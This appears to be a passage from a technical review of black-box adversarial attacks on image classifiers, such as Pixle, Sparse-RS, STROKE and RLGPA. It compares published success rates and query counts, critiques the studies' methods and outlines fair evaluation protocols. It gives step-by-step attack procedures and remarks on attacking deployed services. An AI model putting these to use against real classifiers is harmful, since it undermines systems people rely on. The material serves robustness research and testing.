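The attack starts with noise of the full size ε and the same sign everywhere. Each proposal flips the sign in one superpixel and one colour channel, and the attack keeps the flip unless the margin gets worse. It divides the image into at most four superpixels, tries all of them in random order in each of the three channels, then repeats this with at most 16, 64 and 256 superpixels. These stages take up to 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries, so 1,000 queries are almost enough to finish all four. The attack needs the same scores as Square Attack, and computing the superpixels takes less time than running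 the network.

Oe and colleagues compared Superpixel Attack with four other attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them hardened against attacks. They used 5,000 images per test and a perturbation limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. After 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack had the highest success rate on every model, beating the best of the other four by an average of 2.1 percentage points. On a standard ResNet-50, it reached 87.3%, compared with 84.6% for Square Attack. After only 100 queries on the same network, Superpixel Attack and Square Attack were both at about 47.5%, behind an older attack called SignHunter at 50.1%.

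These rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack. If a network already gets 24% of images wrong, a rate of 87.3% means the attack succeeded on about 83% of the rest. The size of the limit matters even more. With a limit of 0.05, Square Attack broke every correctly classified image in the older ResNet-50 test, usually within a few dozen queries. With a limit about a third of that size, 1,000 queries were no longer enough to break them all.

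Superpixels give a consistent but small gain, so a tester who already has Square Attack running will rarely reach a different conclusion by switching to a superpixel attack.

### The one-pixel attack

Sparse attacks face a different problem, because they have to choose both where to paint and which colour to use. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues describes each changed pixel with five numbers, its column and row and its red, green and blue values. It searches with differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidates and combines them into new ones. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, follow the same approach. Their version works like this:

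1. Create a population of candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Query the model once for each candidate, and compute how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the original class.
3. For each member of the population, make a new candidate by taking the best one so far and adding a fraction of the difference between two randomly chosen members.
4. Mix the new candidate's numbers with those of the existing member.
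5. Query the model for all the new candidates, and keep the better half of the old and new candidates together.
6. Return to step 3 until the attack succeeds or reaches the query limit.

Suppose the best candidate so far is (10, 20, 200, 30, 30), a red pixel in column 10 and row 20. Two random members are (12, 8, 200, 0, 90) and (6, 12, 100, 40, 50), and the fraction is one half. Half of their difference is (3, −2, 50, −20, 20), so the new candidate is (13, 18, 250, 10, 50), a brighter red pixel a few positions away. As the differences between members shrink, the search automatically takes smaller steps.

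Differential evolution's weakness is the number of queries each generation needs. The version of Su and colleagues uses 400 queries before it combines any two candidates. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and finds that differential evolution still dominates this line of research. It also criticises the research for relying on a narrow range of datasets and toy benchmarks. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224 × 224 photograph, so a high success rate on the small images is weak evidence that the attack works on larger ones.

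Botocan and colleagues tested whether the changed pixels should be scattered or form a row, column, diagonal or square. They attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks and four multimodal models, which match images with written descriptions. Scattered pixels worked best against five of the six. The exception was ALIGN, a multimodal model that processes images with a convolutional network. A 4 × 4 square covering less than 0.02% of the image caused an untargeted error in ALIGN 99% of the time.

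ScratchThat (Jere and colleagues, 2019) also uses evolutionary search but draws lines and curves on the image. Two endpoints define a straight line however many pixels it covers, so the search has fewer values to optimize than if it placed each pixel separately. The attack still needs the model's scores to rank its candidates.

### Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues dropped the population and applied random search to sparse changes. Their attack, Sparse-RS, is the most useful sparse comparison for Pixle because it also works on a single image and judges one proposal at a time. The tester sets k, the number of pixels to change, and the attack proceeds as follows:

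1. Choose k pixels at random, and give each one of the eight colours whose channels are all 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta or cyan.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours.
3. Choose the same number of new pixels, and give each a random colour from the eight.
4. Query the model, and keep the exchange if the margin falls.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

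For targeted attacks, the objective is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, so the attacker needs to see that probability even when the class ranks low.

The number of pixels exchanged at each iteration shrinks over the run. With k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack exchanges about 22 pixels at a time for the first 50 iterations, 11 for the next 150, and eventually only two. As with Square Attack, the schedule scales with the query limit. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in the set, so to fix a bad colour at a good position, the attack has to drop the pixel and choose it again later.

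For a linear classifier with two possible values per pixel, Croce and colleagues derive the same formula for the expected number of steps as in the simplified model described earlier. The formula gives about 2,300 queries to find 50 pixels among the 5,000 most useful in a 224 × 224 image, while measuring each pixel separately would take more than 50,000. The lower count depends on accepting any 50 of those 5,000 pixels rather than requiring the best 50.

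These are their results for correctly classified ImageNet images. The limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Goal | Pixels | Network | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 50 | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Untargeted | 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| Untargeted | 150 | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| Untargeted | 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
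| Targeted | 150 | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Targeted | 150 | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The average query counts here include failed attacks at the full query limit, unlike those in the Square Attack results. On the ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, the 5.4% of attacks that failed account for about 540 of the average 1,176 queries. Successful attacks took roughly 670 queries on average.

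With the same budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS also beat the white-box version of PGD₀. The ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of all test images under Sparse-RS and 81.2% under PGD₀. An exact gradient helps only a little in choosing a small set of pixels, because each pixel is either in the set or out of it.

Sparse-RS and Pixle differ in both their search and their colours, so either or both could cause a gap between their success rates. A tester can separate the two effects by changing step 3 (and the starting colours in step 1) so that each new pixel takes the colour of a randomly chosen pixel in the original image. This makes a rearranging attack that searches like Sparse-RS. Comparing it with ordinary Sparse-RS measures the effect of restricting the colours, and comparing it with Pixle at the same k measures the effect of the search. By the containment argument, the best possible result with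 free colours is at least as good as with restricted colours, but the restriction could still help when the attack has only a few hundred queries.

### Learning or borrowing a map of useful pixels

Sparse-RS chooses new pixels at random throughout the run, while several later attacks try to learn which positions matter. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) briefly describes two of these later attacks that use only queries.

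BruSLeAttack (Vo and colleagues, 2024) takes its replacement pixels from a synthetic image. This fixes the colour at each position, so the attack only has to choose which positions to replace. It chooses them with a Bayesian search, which uses each score to update its estimate of where replacements help. The tester limits the number of changed pixels. Like Pixle, BruSLeAttack restricts the colours to make the search smaller, but its colours come from outside the photograph.

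RFPAR (Song and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that generates pixel changes. Training makes the network more likely to repeat changes that did well according to the target's scores. The attack saves the best altered image, then resets the network and continues from that image, so that the network doesn't keep generating the same changes. RFPAR also works on object detectors.

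*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks pixels by the size of a surrogate model's gradient on the image, then goes through them in that order. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three channels by the limit ε. It uses the target model's scores to find the best combination, and keeps it if it reduces the margin. A version without an L-infinity limit can make larger changes.

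At eight queries per pixel, one pass takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 photograph. With 10,000 queries, the attack reaches only 1,250 of the photograph's pixels, or 2.5%, so the result depends heavily on how well the surrogate ranks the pixels. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better rankings than ordinary ones. If Pixle has no surrogate, comparing it with GreedyPixel measures the value of the surrogate as well as the value of using colours that aren't already in the image.

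Sparse attacks are much weaker when they use only a surrogate and make no queries. Song and Jung built sparse adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on ten other ImageNet networks. Conventional gradient attacks that changed about 10% of the pixels fooled the ResNet-50 almost every time, but on average at most 20.3% of the resulting examples fooled the other convolutional networks. Song and Jung's best method raised this to 42.1%, but reached only 13.5% on vision transformers. Ten per cent of the pixels is about 5,000, a hundred times as many as Sparse-RS changed in its smaller test.

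### STROKE

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) returns to simple shapes, painting thin, rotated rectangles onto the image, each in a single colour. In its main untargeted tests, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

The attack first adds strokes. For each one, it tries 25 random positions, angles and colours, and keeps the candidate that gives the true class the lowest probability, even if that probability is higher than before. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack starts refining them. It removes one stroke, tries 25 replacements, and puts the old stroke back unless a replacement does better. In a test on a ResNet-50 with 1% coverage, 10,000 queries and slightly different strokes, refinement raised the untargeted success rate from 64.0% to 84.6%.

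Untargeted STROKE needs only the top label and its probability, as Pixle does. These are its results on 500 ImageNet images per network, with 1% coverage and at most 5,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 5,000 queries in the averages.

| Network | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 1,045 | 20.2% | 4,551 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 231 | 57.6% | 3,536 |
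| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 95.2% | 880 | 43.2% | 4,059 |

The query limit explains part of the gap between the two goals, since doubling it raised targeted success on the ResNet-50 to 31.8%. The median targeted Sparse-RS attack on a ResNet-50 took 6,960 queries, so Sparse-RS had also succeeded on fewer than half of the images after 5,000 queries. The shape of the changes probably matters too, because a few coloured lines can hide the features that identify a dog but seldom make it look like a specific target class, such as a particular kind of boat.

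STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage over all images in the batch reaches 1%, so a single image can exceed that figure. Images that the attack breaks early stay in the average with only a few strokes, which leaves room for more on the difficult ones. If four fifths of the images finish at 0.2% coverage, the rest could reach 4.2% before the attack stops, unless it hits its maximum number of strokes first. To compare STROKE with Pixle or Sparse-RS, a tester should attack one image at a time or reject any candidate above the pixel limit.

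Gupta and colleagues took most of the competing figures in their main comparison from an earlier paper. They also reran two rivals on the same images and hardware, attacking a ResNet-50 with 2% coverage and a limit of 10,000 queries. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of 796 queries. IMPACT, a 2025 attack that evolves irregular patches, reached 95.8% with 839. Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS that paints one square patch, reached 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE's clearest advantage was computing time. It took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 22.5 for IMPACT and 0.77 for Patch-RS. This difference matters when testing a local model, but has little effect on attacks that spend most of their time waiting for an online service to respond.

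### Attacks that read only the label

Most decision-based attacks start from an image with a wrong label and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack does this with a random walk. At each step it proposes a small random change that also brings the image closer to the original, and keeps the change if the label is still wrong. The resulting perturbation is usually dense noise with a small L2 norm. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that even the most efficient black-box attacks before SimBA, including the Boundary Attack, typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries.

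HopSkipJump improved on the random walk by taking larger steps and using binary search to find where the label changes between the current image and the original. It averages the two images and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, it continues searching in the half of the interval nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

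Restoring pixels is a natural way to make changes sparse. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026) begins with an image that has the wrong label and many altered colour values. It returns a group of these values to their originals, queries the model, and keeps the restoration if the label is still wrong. Each group normally contains 0.1% to 0.4% of the values that still differ, so the groups get smaller as the attack progresses. The attack can restore the least altered values first, restore the most altered groups first, or favour values that it has often restored successfully in earlier groups. A small network uses reinforcement learning to choose the next order and group size.

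Zhou and colleagues count colour values, not pixels, so a limit of 0.1% on ImageNet corresponds to between 50 and 150 pixels. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Goal | Queries | Within 1% of values | Within 0.5% | Within 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.0% |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 88.5% | 75.5% | 3.5% |

SparseEvo, an earlier label-only attack that evolves sets of pixels to restore, succeeded on 21.5% of images in the strictest untargeted test and 29.0% in the targeted test with a 0.5% limit. However, it does better than RLGPA when queries are scarce. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries and a 5% limit, SparseEvo succeeded on 90% of images and RLGPA on 24%. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA led 99% to 95%.

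RLGPA learns from one image to the next. When Zhou and colleagues reset its network before each image, the median number of changed values in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 24.5 to 122.5. The order of the images can affect the result, and the attack is at a disadvantage on the first few. The learning may also be unnecessary. A fixed rule that always favoured previously successful restorations ended with a median of 25.5, which was not significantly different statistically from the full method. That rule is much easier to implement and treats every image the same way.

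A label-only rearranging attack that starts from a scrambled photograph could restore pixels in the same way. It would have to restore all three channels of a pixel together, because restoring only one channel would mix two colours into a new colour.

### The attacks side by side

The table gives typical figures for untargeted attacks, where possible on ImageNet and VGG-16, because Pixle's published ResNet-50 figures don't match its stated settings. Some papers use a variant of VGG-16 with an extra normalisation step. The average query counts for Bandits, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack cover successful attacks only, while the other averages include failed attacks, counted as using the full query limit. The attacks also differ in how they may change the image, so a lower query count doesn't by itself mean a better attack.

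| Attack | Access needed | Permitted change | Source of new pixel values | Typical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation (Bandits) | Scores | L-infinity 0.05 | Added noise | 394 on average, 98.0% success |
| SimBA-DCT | Top label and its probability | L2 5 | Added low-frequency waves | 452 on average, 92.1% success |
| Square Attack | Two highest scores | L-infinity 0.05 | Added noise in squares | 31 on average, 100% success |
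| Superpixel Attack | Two highest scores | L-infinity 4/255 | Added noise in superpixels | Tested at 100 and 1,000 |
| One-pixel attack | Scores | One or a few pixels | Any colour | Up to about 40,000 |
| Sparse-RS | Two highest scores | 50 pixels | Eight extreme colours | 737 on average, 97.6% success |
| GreedyPixel | Two highest scores and a surrogate | ε per colour value | Original value plus or minus ε | 8 per pixel tested |
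| STROKE | Top label and its probability | 1% of pixels, averaged over the batch | Random colours | 231 on average, 100% success |
| Boundary Attack | Label | As small an L2 distance as possible | Random steps from a misclassified image | Tens of thousands or more |
| RLGPA | Label | As few colour values as possible | A misclassified starting image | 5,000 on ResNet-50, 89.0% success within 0.1% of values |
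| Pixle (3 × 3 patches) | Top label and its probability | Up to 9 pixels per restart, 98.5 changed on average | The image itself | 519 on average, 99.0% success |

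## Judging which misclassifications the attacks reliably produce

Three studies have compared Pixle with additive attacks on the same images, and in nearly every test Pixle had the highest success rate of the black-box attacks. But the competing attacks were often weak, more tightly limited, or run under unstated limits. There is a lot of evidence for untargeted errors, little for targeted ones, and almost none for errors that transfer from one model to another.

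### Untargeted errors on photographs

In the 2022 paper, Pomponi and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset: Pixle, ScratchThat (which draws coloured curves), and the one-pixel attack (which here changed five pixels per image).

| Dataset and network | One-pixel success | ScratchThat success | ScratchThat pixels | Pixle success | Pixle pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
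| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 64.7% | 99.7% | 38.3 | 100% | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.5% | 99.3% | 27.6 | 100% | 20.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 21.0% | 69.7% | 49.1 | 99.6% | 59.0 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 76.6% | 48.6 | 100% | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 47.7% | 82.6% | 175.2 | 98.0% | 155.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9% | 81.8% | 143.0 | 99.0% | 98.5 |

The one-pixel attack had far fewer pixels to work with than Pixle, but that isn't the only reason it did badly. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, Sparse-RS attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same limit of five pixels and up to 10,000 queries. Only 6.8% of the test images were still classified correctly afterwards, and with ten pixels only 0.1%. So five pixels are usually enough on images this small, and the one-pixel attack's search failed to find them. Its rates in the table are roughly normal for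 the method, since Morshed and colleagues list 42–71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (The identical 31.9% on two different datasets may be a copying error.)

ScratchThat is a better comparison because it changed about as many pixels as Pixle. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks differ by at most seven images in 1,000. On the larger images Pixle leads by 15 to 30 percentage points, which is too much to attribute to the choice of images.

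The query counts are less trustworthy. Pomponi and colleagues report 5,100 queries for the one-pixel attack in five of the six tests, with no variation between images. That is the attack's limit, because a population of 100 uses 100 queries to start and 100 more in each of 50 rounds. All the attacks were supposed to stop at the first misclassification, so a single early success would have lowered the average. The 5,100 is therefore the most queries the attack could have used, and dividing it by Pixle's 119 doesn't measure how many queries Pixle saves.

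For ScratchThat, the paper lists 50 rounds with a population of 50, which comes to 2,550 queries by the same calculation. But the results show 1,010 queries in all four tests on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, again with no variation. 100 rounds with a population of 10 would produce that number. If those were the real settings, ScratchThat's query budget was about a fifth of Pixle's 5,000.

The published figures are enough to check whether this matters for some of the tests. Pixle's clearest win in the paper is on the TinyImageNet VGG16, where it took 87 queries on average with a standard deviation of 201. At most 4.5% of its attacks can have taken more than 1,010 queries, whatever the shape of the distribution. Pixle would therefore have succeeded on at least 95% of the images under ScratchThat's apparent limit, compared with ScratchThat's 76.6%, and it changed fewer than half as many pixels.

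Pixle's lead over ScratchThat on ImageNet is less secure. Pomponi and colleagues report that Pixle had fooled the ResNet50 on about 80% of the images after roughly 750 queries. ScratchThat reached 82.6% with a query limit that was probably 1,010. The two attacks may have been about equal at similar numbers of queries, and Pixle may have pulled ahead only because it could continue to 5,000. The ResNet50 figures are also among those that don't match Pixle's stated settings.

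Neither Pixle paper includes Sparse-RS, although it had been available since 2020. Results from separate papers allow a rough comparison with Pixle's one-pixel patches on ImageNet:

| Network | Attack | Success | Average queries | Query limit | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixle | 94.5% | 1,417 | 5,000 | 28.9 on average, at most 100 |
| ResNet-50 | Sparse-RS | 94.6% | 1,176 | 10,000 | 50 |
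| VGG-16 | Pixle | 95.6% | 1,194 | 5,000 | 24.4 on average, at most 100 |
| VGG-16 | Sparse-RS | 97.6% | 737 | 10,000 | 50 |

The images and possibly the network weights differ, so small gaps are not meaningful. Still, Pixle no longer has a large lead over the one-pixel attack. BruSLeAttack is in the same range. Wang and colleagues measured a 98.0% success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an average of 913 queries.

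A tester can expect either kind of attack, when untargeted, to make an undefended convolutional network misclassify nearly every photograph within a few thousand queries. The published results don't establish that rearranging pixels works better than changing their values.

### Newer networks and infrared images

In 2023, Pomponi and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more recent ImageNet networks, ResNeXt-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Both are convolutional, but ConvNeXt borrows parts of its design from vision transformers. Pixle again had a higher success rate than the one-pixel attack and ScratchThat. ConvNeXt was harder to attack than ResNeXt; the one-pixel attack failed every time on it, and ScratchThat did worse than on ResNeXt.

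The one-pixel attack was still limited to five pixels, about 0.01% of an ImageNet image. Pixle's limit is unclear because the paper gives its patch size as 1% of the image, which could mean about 500 pixels, or only four if it refers to the Torchattacks setting 0.01. The published configuration files should show which is correct.

The study also used 477 scenes in nine categories, each photographed in both colour and near-infrared light. Pomponi and colleagues trained separate networks on the two versions and found that the infrared networks were generally better at resisting attacks that insert coloured pixels. A near-infrared image has one channel, so an attacker can choose only a pixel's brightness. This restricts a rearranging attack less, because such an attack doesn't allow a free choice of colours even in a colour image.

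It's hard to say whether infrared light itself made a difference. Training a third network on greyscale versions of the colour photographs would have separated the effect of infrared from the effect of having one channel. The test set was also only a tenth of the scenes, or about 48 images, so a single image changes the success rate by at least two percentage points.

### Handwritten Arabic letters

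El Khayati and colleagues attacked four small convolutional networks, each trained on two datasets of handwritten characters, IFHCDB and AHCD. They compared Pixle with Square Attack and with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel value without using the model's outputs.

| Dataset and network | Gaussian noise | Square Attack | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFHCDB, MobileNet | 71.5% | 75.7% | 99.98% |
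| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet | 52.2% | 56.0% | 100% |
| IFHCDB, ShuffleNet | 70.6% | 74.6% | 100% |
| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 73.5% | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| AHCD, MobileNet | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet | 92.1% | 94.0% | 11.4% |
| AHCD, ShuffleNet | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 89.7% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

Pixle succeeded on at least 94% of images in seven of the eight tests. El Khayati and colleagues don't state the strength of the noise, the limit on Square Attack's changes, or the number of queries, so the columns can't be ranked.

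The noise results on AHCD suggest that something was wrong with the test or the networks. Gaussian noise reduced ShuffleNet's accuracy to 3.57% and MobileNet's to 3.54%. The test set has 3,360 images, so the networks classified 120 and 119 of them correctly. AHCD has 28 letters, and if they are equally common, each has 120 test images. The simplest explanation is that each network labeled almost every noisy image as the same letter, and was right only when the image showed that letter.

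Square Attack also left both networks at 3.54% accuracy. A search guided by the model's scores should be able to do better than that, and Pixle did, reducing MobileNet's accuracy to 0.21%. Possibly the noise was so strong that little of the letters remained, or the networks had seen only clean backgrounds and failed under faint noise. In either case, Pixle's 99.8% success rate on MobileNet is only 3.5 points above what an attacker gets without any search.

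The IFHCDB results are more informative, because noise alone left accuracy at 25–46%. But Square Attack beat blind noise by only about four points on three of the four networks, which is surprisingly little for such a strong attack. It may have been allowed very few queries or held to a tighter limit than the noise.

Pixle clearly fails only against SqueezeNet on AHCD. Noise fooled the same network on 92% of images, so the network isn't robust in general. It may depend on a clean background, which Pixle leaves mostly intact, or Pixle's search may have stalled. Rerunning Pixle with several times as many restarts, and recording whether the true class's probability falls at all, would help distinguish these explanations.

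### Targeted errors

The only targeted results for Pixle come from tests on a single CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 paper. Pomponi and colleagues took 20 correctly classified images from each of the ten classes and tried to make the network classify them as each of the other classes. Pixle succeeded every time for almost all pairs of classes, and ScratchThat did so for about half of them. The one-pixel attack failed on most pairs.

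The paper reports 200 attacks, but 200 images with nine targets each would make 1,800. If there were only 200, each of the 90 pairs would have been tested about twice. Even 20 successes out of 20 leave some doubt about a pair, because an attack with a true success rate of 86% would produce that result about 5% of the time. The overall pattern across pairs is stronger evidence than any single perfect score.

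Targeted attacks are also unusually easy when there are only ten classes. With 1,000 classes, the target class starts with a tiny probability and may look nothing like the original object. On ImageNet, the median targeted Sparse-RS attack needed 150 pixels and about 5,000 to 7,000 queries. Pixle's usual limit of 5,000 queries might therefore be too low for many images, but nobody has reported trying targeted Pixle attacks on ImageNet.

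Botocan and colleagues ran targeted attacks that repainted up to 16 pixels and used up to 30,000 queries. The best attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on less than 45% of 100 images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was easier to fool, with a success rate of 68%. Untargeted attacks succeeded about five percentage points more often on ResNet-50 and ten points more often on CLIP.

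### Transferred errors

An attacker can transfer a rearrangement in two ways. They can submit the finished image to a second model, as with any adversarial example, or repeat the same moves on a second image, which reuses only the positions and takes the colours from the second image.

Pomponi and colleagues tested the second way in 2023. They attacked a colour photograph, repeated the successful moves on the infrared photograph of the same scene, and gave the altered image to the infrared network. They also did the reverse. Their attack, Wixle, uses the first network's gradients, so the experiment doesn't measure what Pixle could do with queries alone.

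Moving one pixel at a time worked well on the first network but had no effect on the second. Moving 10% of the pixels at a time, or 17,640 pixels in a 420 × 420 image, fooled the second network more often. Pomponi and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance of hitting sensitive pixels, rather than to a weakness that the two networks share. Moving the same number of randomly chosen pixels would have been a useful control. If that fooled the second network as often, damage to the image alone would explain the result.

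None of the three studies tests Pixle's finished images on a second model. Song and Jung found that conventional additive sparse attacks built on a ResNet-50 fooled five vision transformers at most 6.9% of the time on average, even with about 10% of the pixels changed. Pixle stops as soon as its target misclassifies the image, usually by a small margin, so its images probably transfer poorly too.

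Dense noise can transfer much better. El Khayati and colleagues computed noise on a separate network, EfficientNet, and tested the altered images on their four IFHCDB networks. MobileNet's accuracy stayed at about 85%, but MnasNet's fell to 4%. They could have tested Pixle the same way, by running it against EfficientNet and saving the images.

### Models without a Pixle result

None of these studies tests Pixle on a vision transformer, an image-text model or a deployed service. The only hardened classifiers it attacks are ones that Pomponi and colleagues trained themselves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and Song and Jung's paper mention Pixle but don't run it.

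Results on ordinary convolutional networks are a poor guide to other types of model, which can be either more or less robust. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 to 5.3%, while XCiT, a transformer trained to resist dense noise, kept 40.3%. Botocan and colleagues found that image-text models were easier to fool than two ordinary classifiers.

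Deployed services also make these attacks harder because they often shrink an image before classifying it. Botocan and colleagues avoided this problem by altering images that had already been resized, and the Pixle experiments also used images at the network's input size. Suppose an attacker has to upload a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and the service reduces it to 224 by averaging. Each pixel in the reduced image then combines about 300 original ones, so moving a single original pixel has almost no effect. The attacker would have to move whole blocks, or include the resizing in the search and accept a larger change.

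### Can people see the changes?

Like Pomponi and colleagues, El Khayati and colleagues describe their changes as barely noticeable, but neither group reports showing the images to viewers.

A single pixel is often large enough to see. On an ordinary desktop monitor viewed from 60 centimetres, it covers about 1.5 arcminutes, and a person with normal eyesight can make out details of about one arcminute. Contrast matters more than size at this scale. A white pixel stands out in a plain blue sky but can disappear in gravel or leaves. On a sharp phone screen, the same pixel may be too small to notice. CIFAR-10 images are so small that people nearly always enlarge them, making each pixel a conspicuous square.

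The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of visibility because it counts a pixel that became one shade darker the same as one that went from black to white. The 98.5 pixels that Pixle changes on the ImageNet VGG16 are only 0.2% of the image, but as scattered bright specks they could be easy to spot. A tester can get a better first estimate by measuring how much each changed pixel differs from its immediate neighbours.

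Viewers can be asked whether they can tell that someone has altered an image, and whether they still recognise what it shows. An adversarial example only has to pass the second test. Most photographs would surely pass with 0.2% of their pixels changed, but handwritten Arabic letters might not, because several share a basic shape and differ only in their dots. One dot below the line makes the letter *bāʾ*, two above make *tāʾ*, and three above *thāʾ*. On a 32 × 32 image a dot may be only a few pixels, and a patch of background copied over it can erase it, in which case the network's new answer might be correct.

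A small study could show viewers the original and altered images in random order, ask them to name the letter or object in each, and separately ask whether the image looks altered. It should ask both questions about the originals too, since people also make mistakes on those. Attacks that change the label viewers give shouldn't count as successes.

### A fair comparison

A tester who wants to know whether Pixle beats a sparse additive attack such as Sparse-RS on a particular classifier could proceed as follows:

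1. Select at least 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly, and use the same ones for every attack. Tune patch sizes and other settings on different images.
2. Set the same maximum number of changed pixels for each image, for example 50 on ImageNet. Reject any candidate above it before querying the model.
3. Give both attacks the same scores and the same query limit, such as 5,000, and count every call to the model.
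4. Stop each attack at the first misclassified image, then check the saved image with a fresh query that doesn't count towards the limit.
5. Repeat the whole test with at least three random seeds.
6. For every number of queries up to the limit, plot the share of images each attack has broken so far. Keep the failures in the total.

The pixel limit has to apply to each image, not to the average across images, as it did in STROKE's tests. Song and Jung found that this choice can reverse a ranking of attacks. Two attacks, GPG and TSAA, transferred better than conventional gradient attacks when the limit was an average of about 10% of the pixels, but more than 60% of their images individually exceeded 10%. When Song and Jung counted those images as failures, the success rates of GPG and TSAA fell to 8.0% and 6.4%, below a gradient attack's 13.6%.

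Pixle can't deliberately undo its changes, so it is practically finished once it reaches the pixel limit. It can start again from the original image to use the remaining queries. Sparse-RS doesn't need to restart, since it exchanges old pixels for new ones.

The plot also avoids the bias in average query counts that made SimBA-DCT look faster than Square Attack. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes the same bias in one-pixel attacks on ImageNet, where a method with a much lower success rate had much lower query counts.

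Since both attacks are run on the same images, the tester should look at the images on which they disagree. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does this with McNemar's test, which calculates how often such an uneven split would occur if each disagreement were a coin toss. In two of its comparisons on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attacks differed by a net 12 images, or 1.2 percentage points. The disagreements in the first comparison split 17 to 5, which is fairly convincing evidence of a difference because chance would produce such an uneven split only about 2% of the time. In the second they split 34 to 22, which is weak evidence because it would happen by chance about 14% of the time.

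Dense attacks need a separate plot with their own limit, and a high success rate alone doesn't show which of them is better. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of three datasets, but on two of the datasets another attack also reached 100% with much smaller changes.

### Pixle with random colours

Even if Pixle beat Sparse-RS in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show that rearrangement was the reason, since the two attacks also search differently. The most direct control is to run Pixle with the same patches, destinations, restarts and acceptance rule, but give each destination pixel a random colour instead of a copied one.

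This means that the colours no longer come from the image and that neighbouring pixels in a patch no longer resemble one another. A third version can separate these effects by copying the patch from a different photograph, chosen at random for each candidate. The copied patch has natural colours and neighbouring pixels that resemble one another, but its colours don't come from the image being attacked.

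All three versions need the same pixel limit. A random colour nearly always changes the pixel, while a copied colour may match the one already there, so the versions can reach the limit at different rates.

| Result at the same pixel and query limits | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All three versions do about equally well | The source of the colours hardly matters. Pixle succeeds because of its search and the number of pixels it may change. |
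| Random colours do best | Using only the image's own colours holds the attacker back, and a test with Pixle alone makes the classifier look safer than it is. |
| The image's own colours and those from another photograph do equally well, and both beat random colours | Natural colours or similar neighbours help the search, but they don't have to come from the image under attack. |
| The image's own colours beat both alternatives | Something about this particular image's colours helps the attack. This is the only result that would favour rearrangement as such. |

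Even the last result would reflect the search, since an ideal attack with free colours can't do worse than one limited to the image's own colours. The curves may also cross, with the limited attack leading at first and then falling behind when the remaining images need a colour they don't contain.

The differences may be small. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared random extreme colours with colours chosen from the gradient, in an otherwise identical sparse attack on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. After 10,000 steps, random colours left 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images unbroken than gradient-chosen ones. If the colour source matters about as much for Pixle, 100 images won't be enough to detect the difference, and even 1,000 may not be.

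Pixle is also worth running without search, by submitting random rearrangements of the original image and never building on the good ones. Botocan and colleagues included a similar baseline for additive attacks. Random 4 × 4 patches fooled the image-text model ALIGN on 85% of images within 30,000 tries, compared with 99% for the evolutionary search. If random rearrangement comes that close to Pixle, most of the success rate reflects the classifier's fragility, and comparing search methods on that classifier won't reveal much.

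## Defending a classifier and testing the defence

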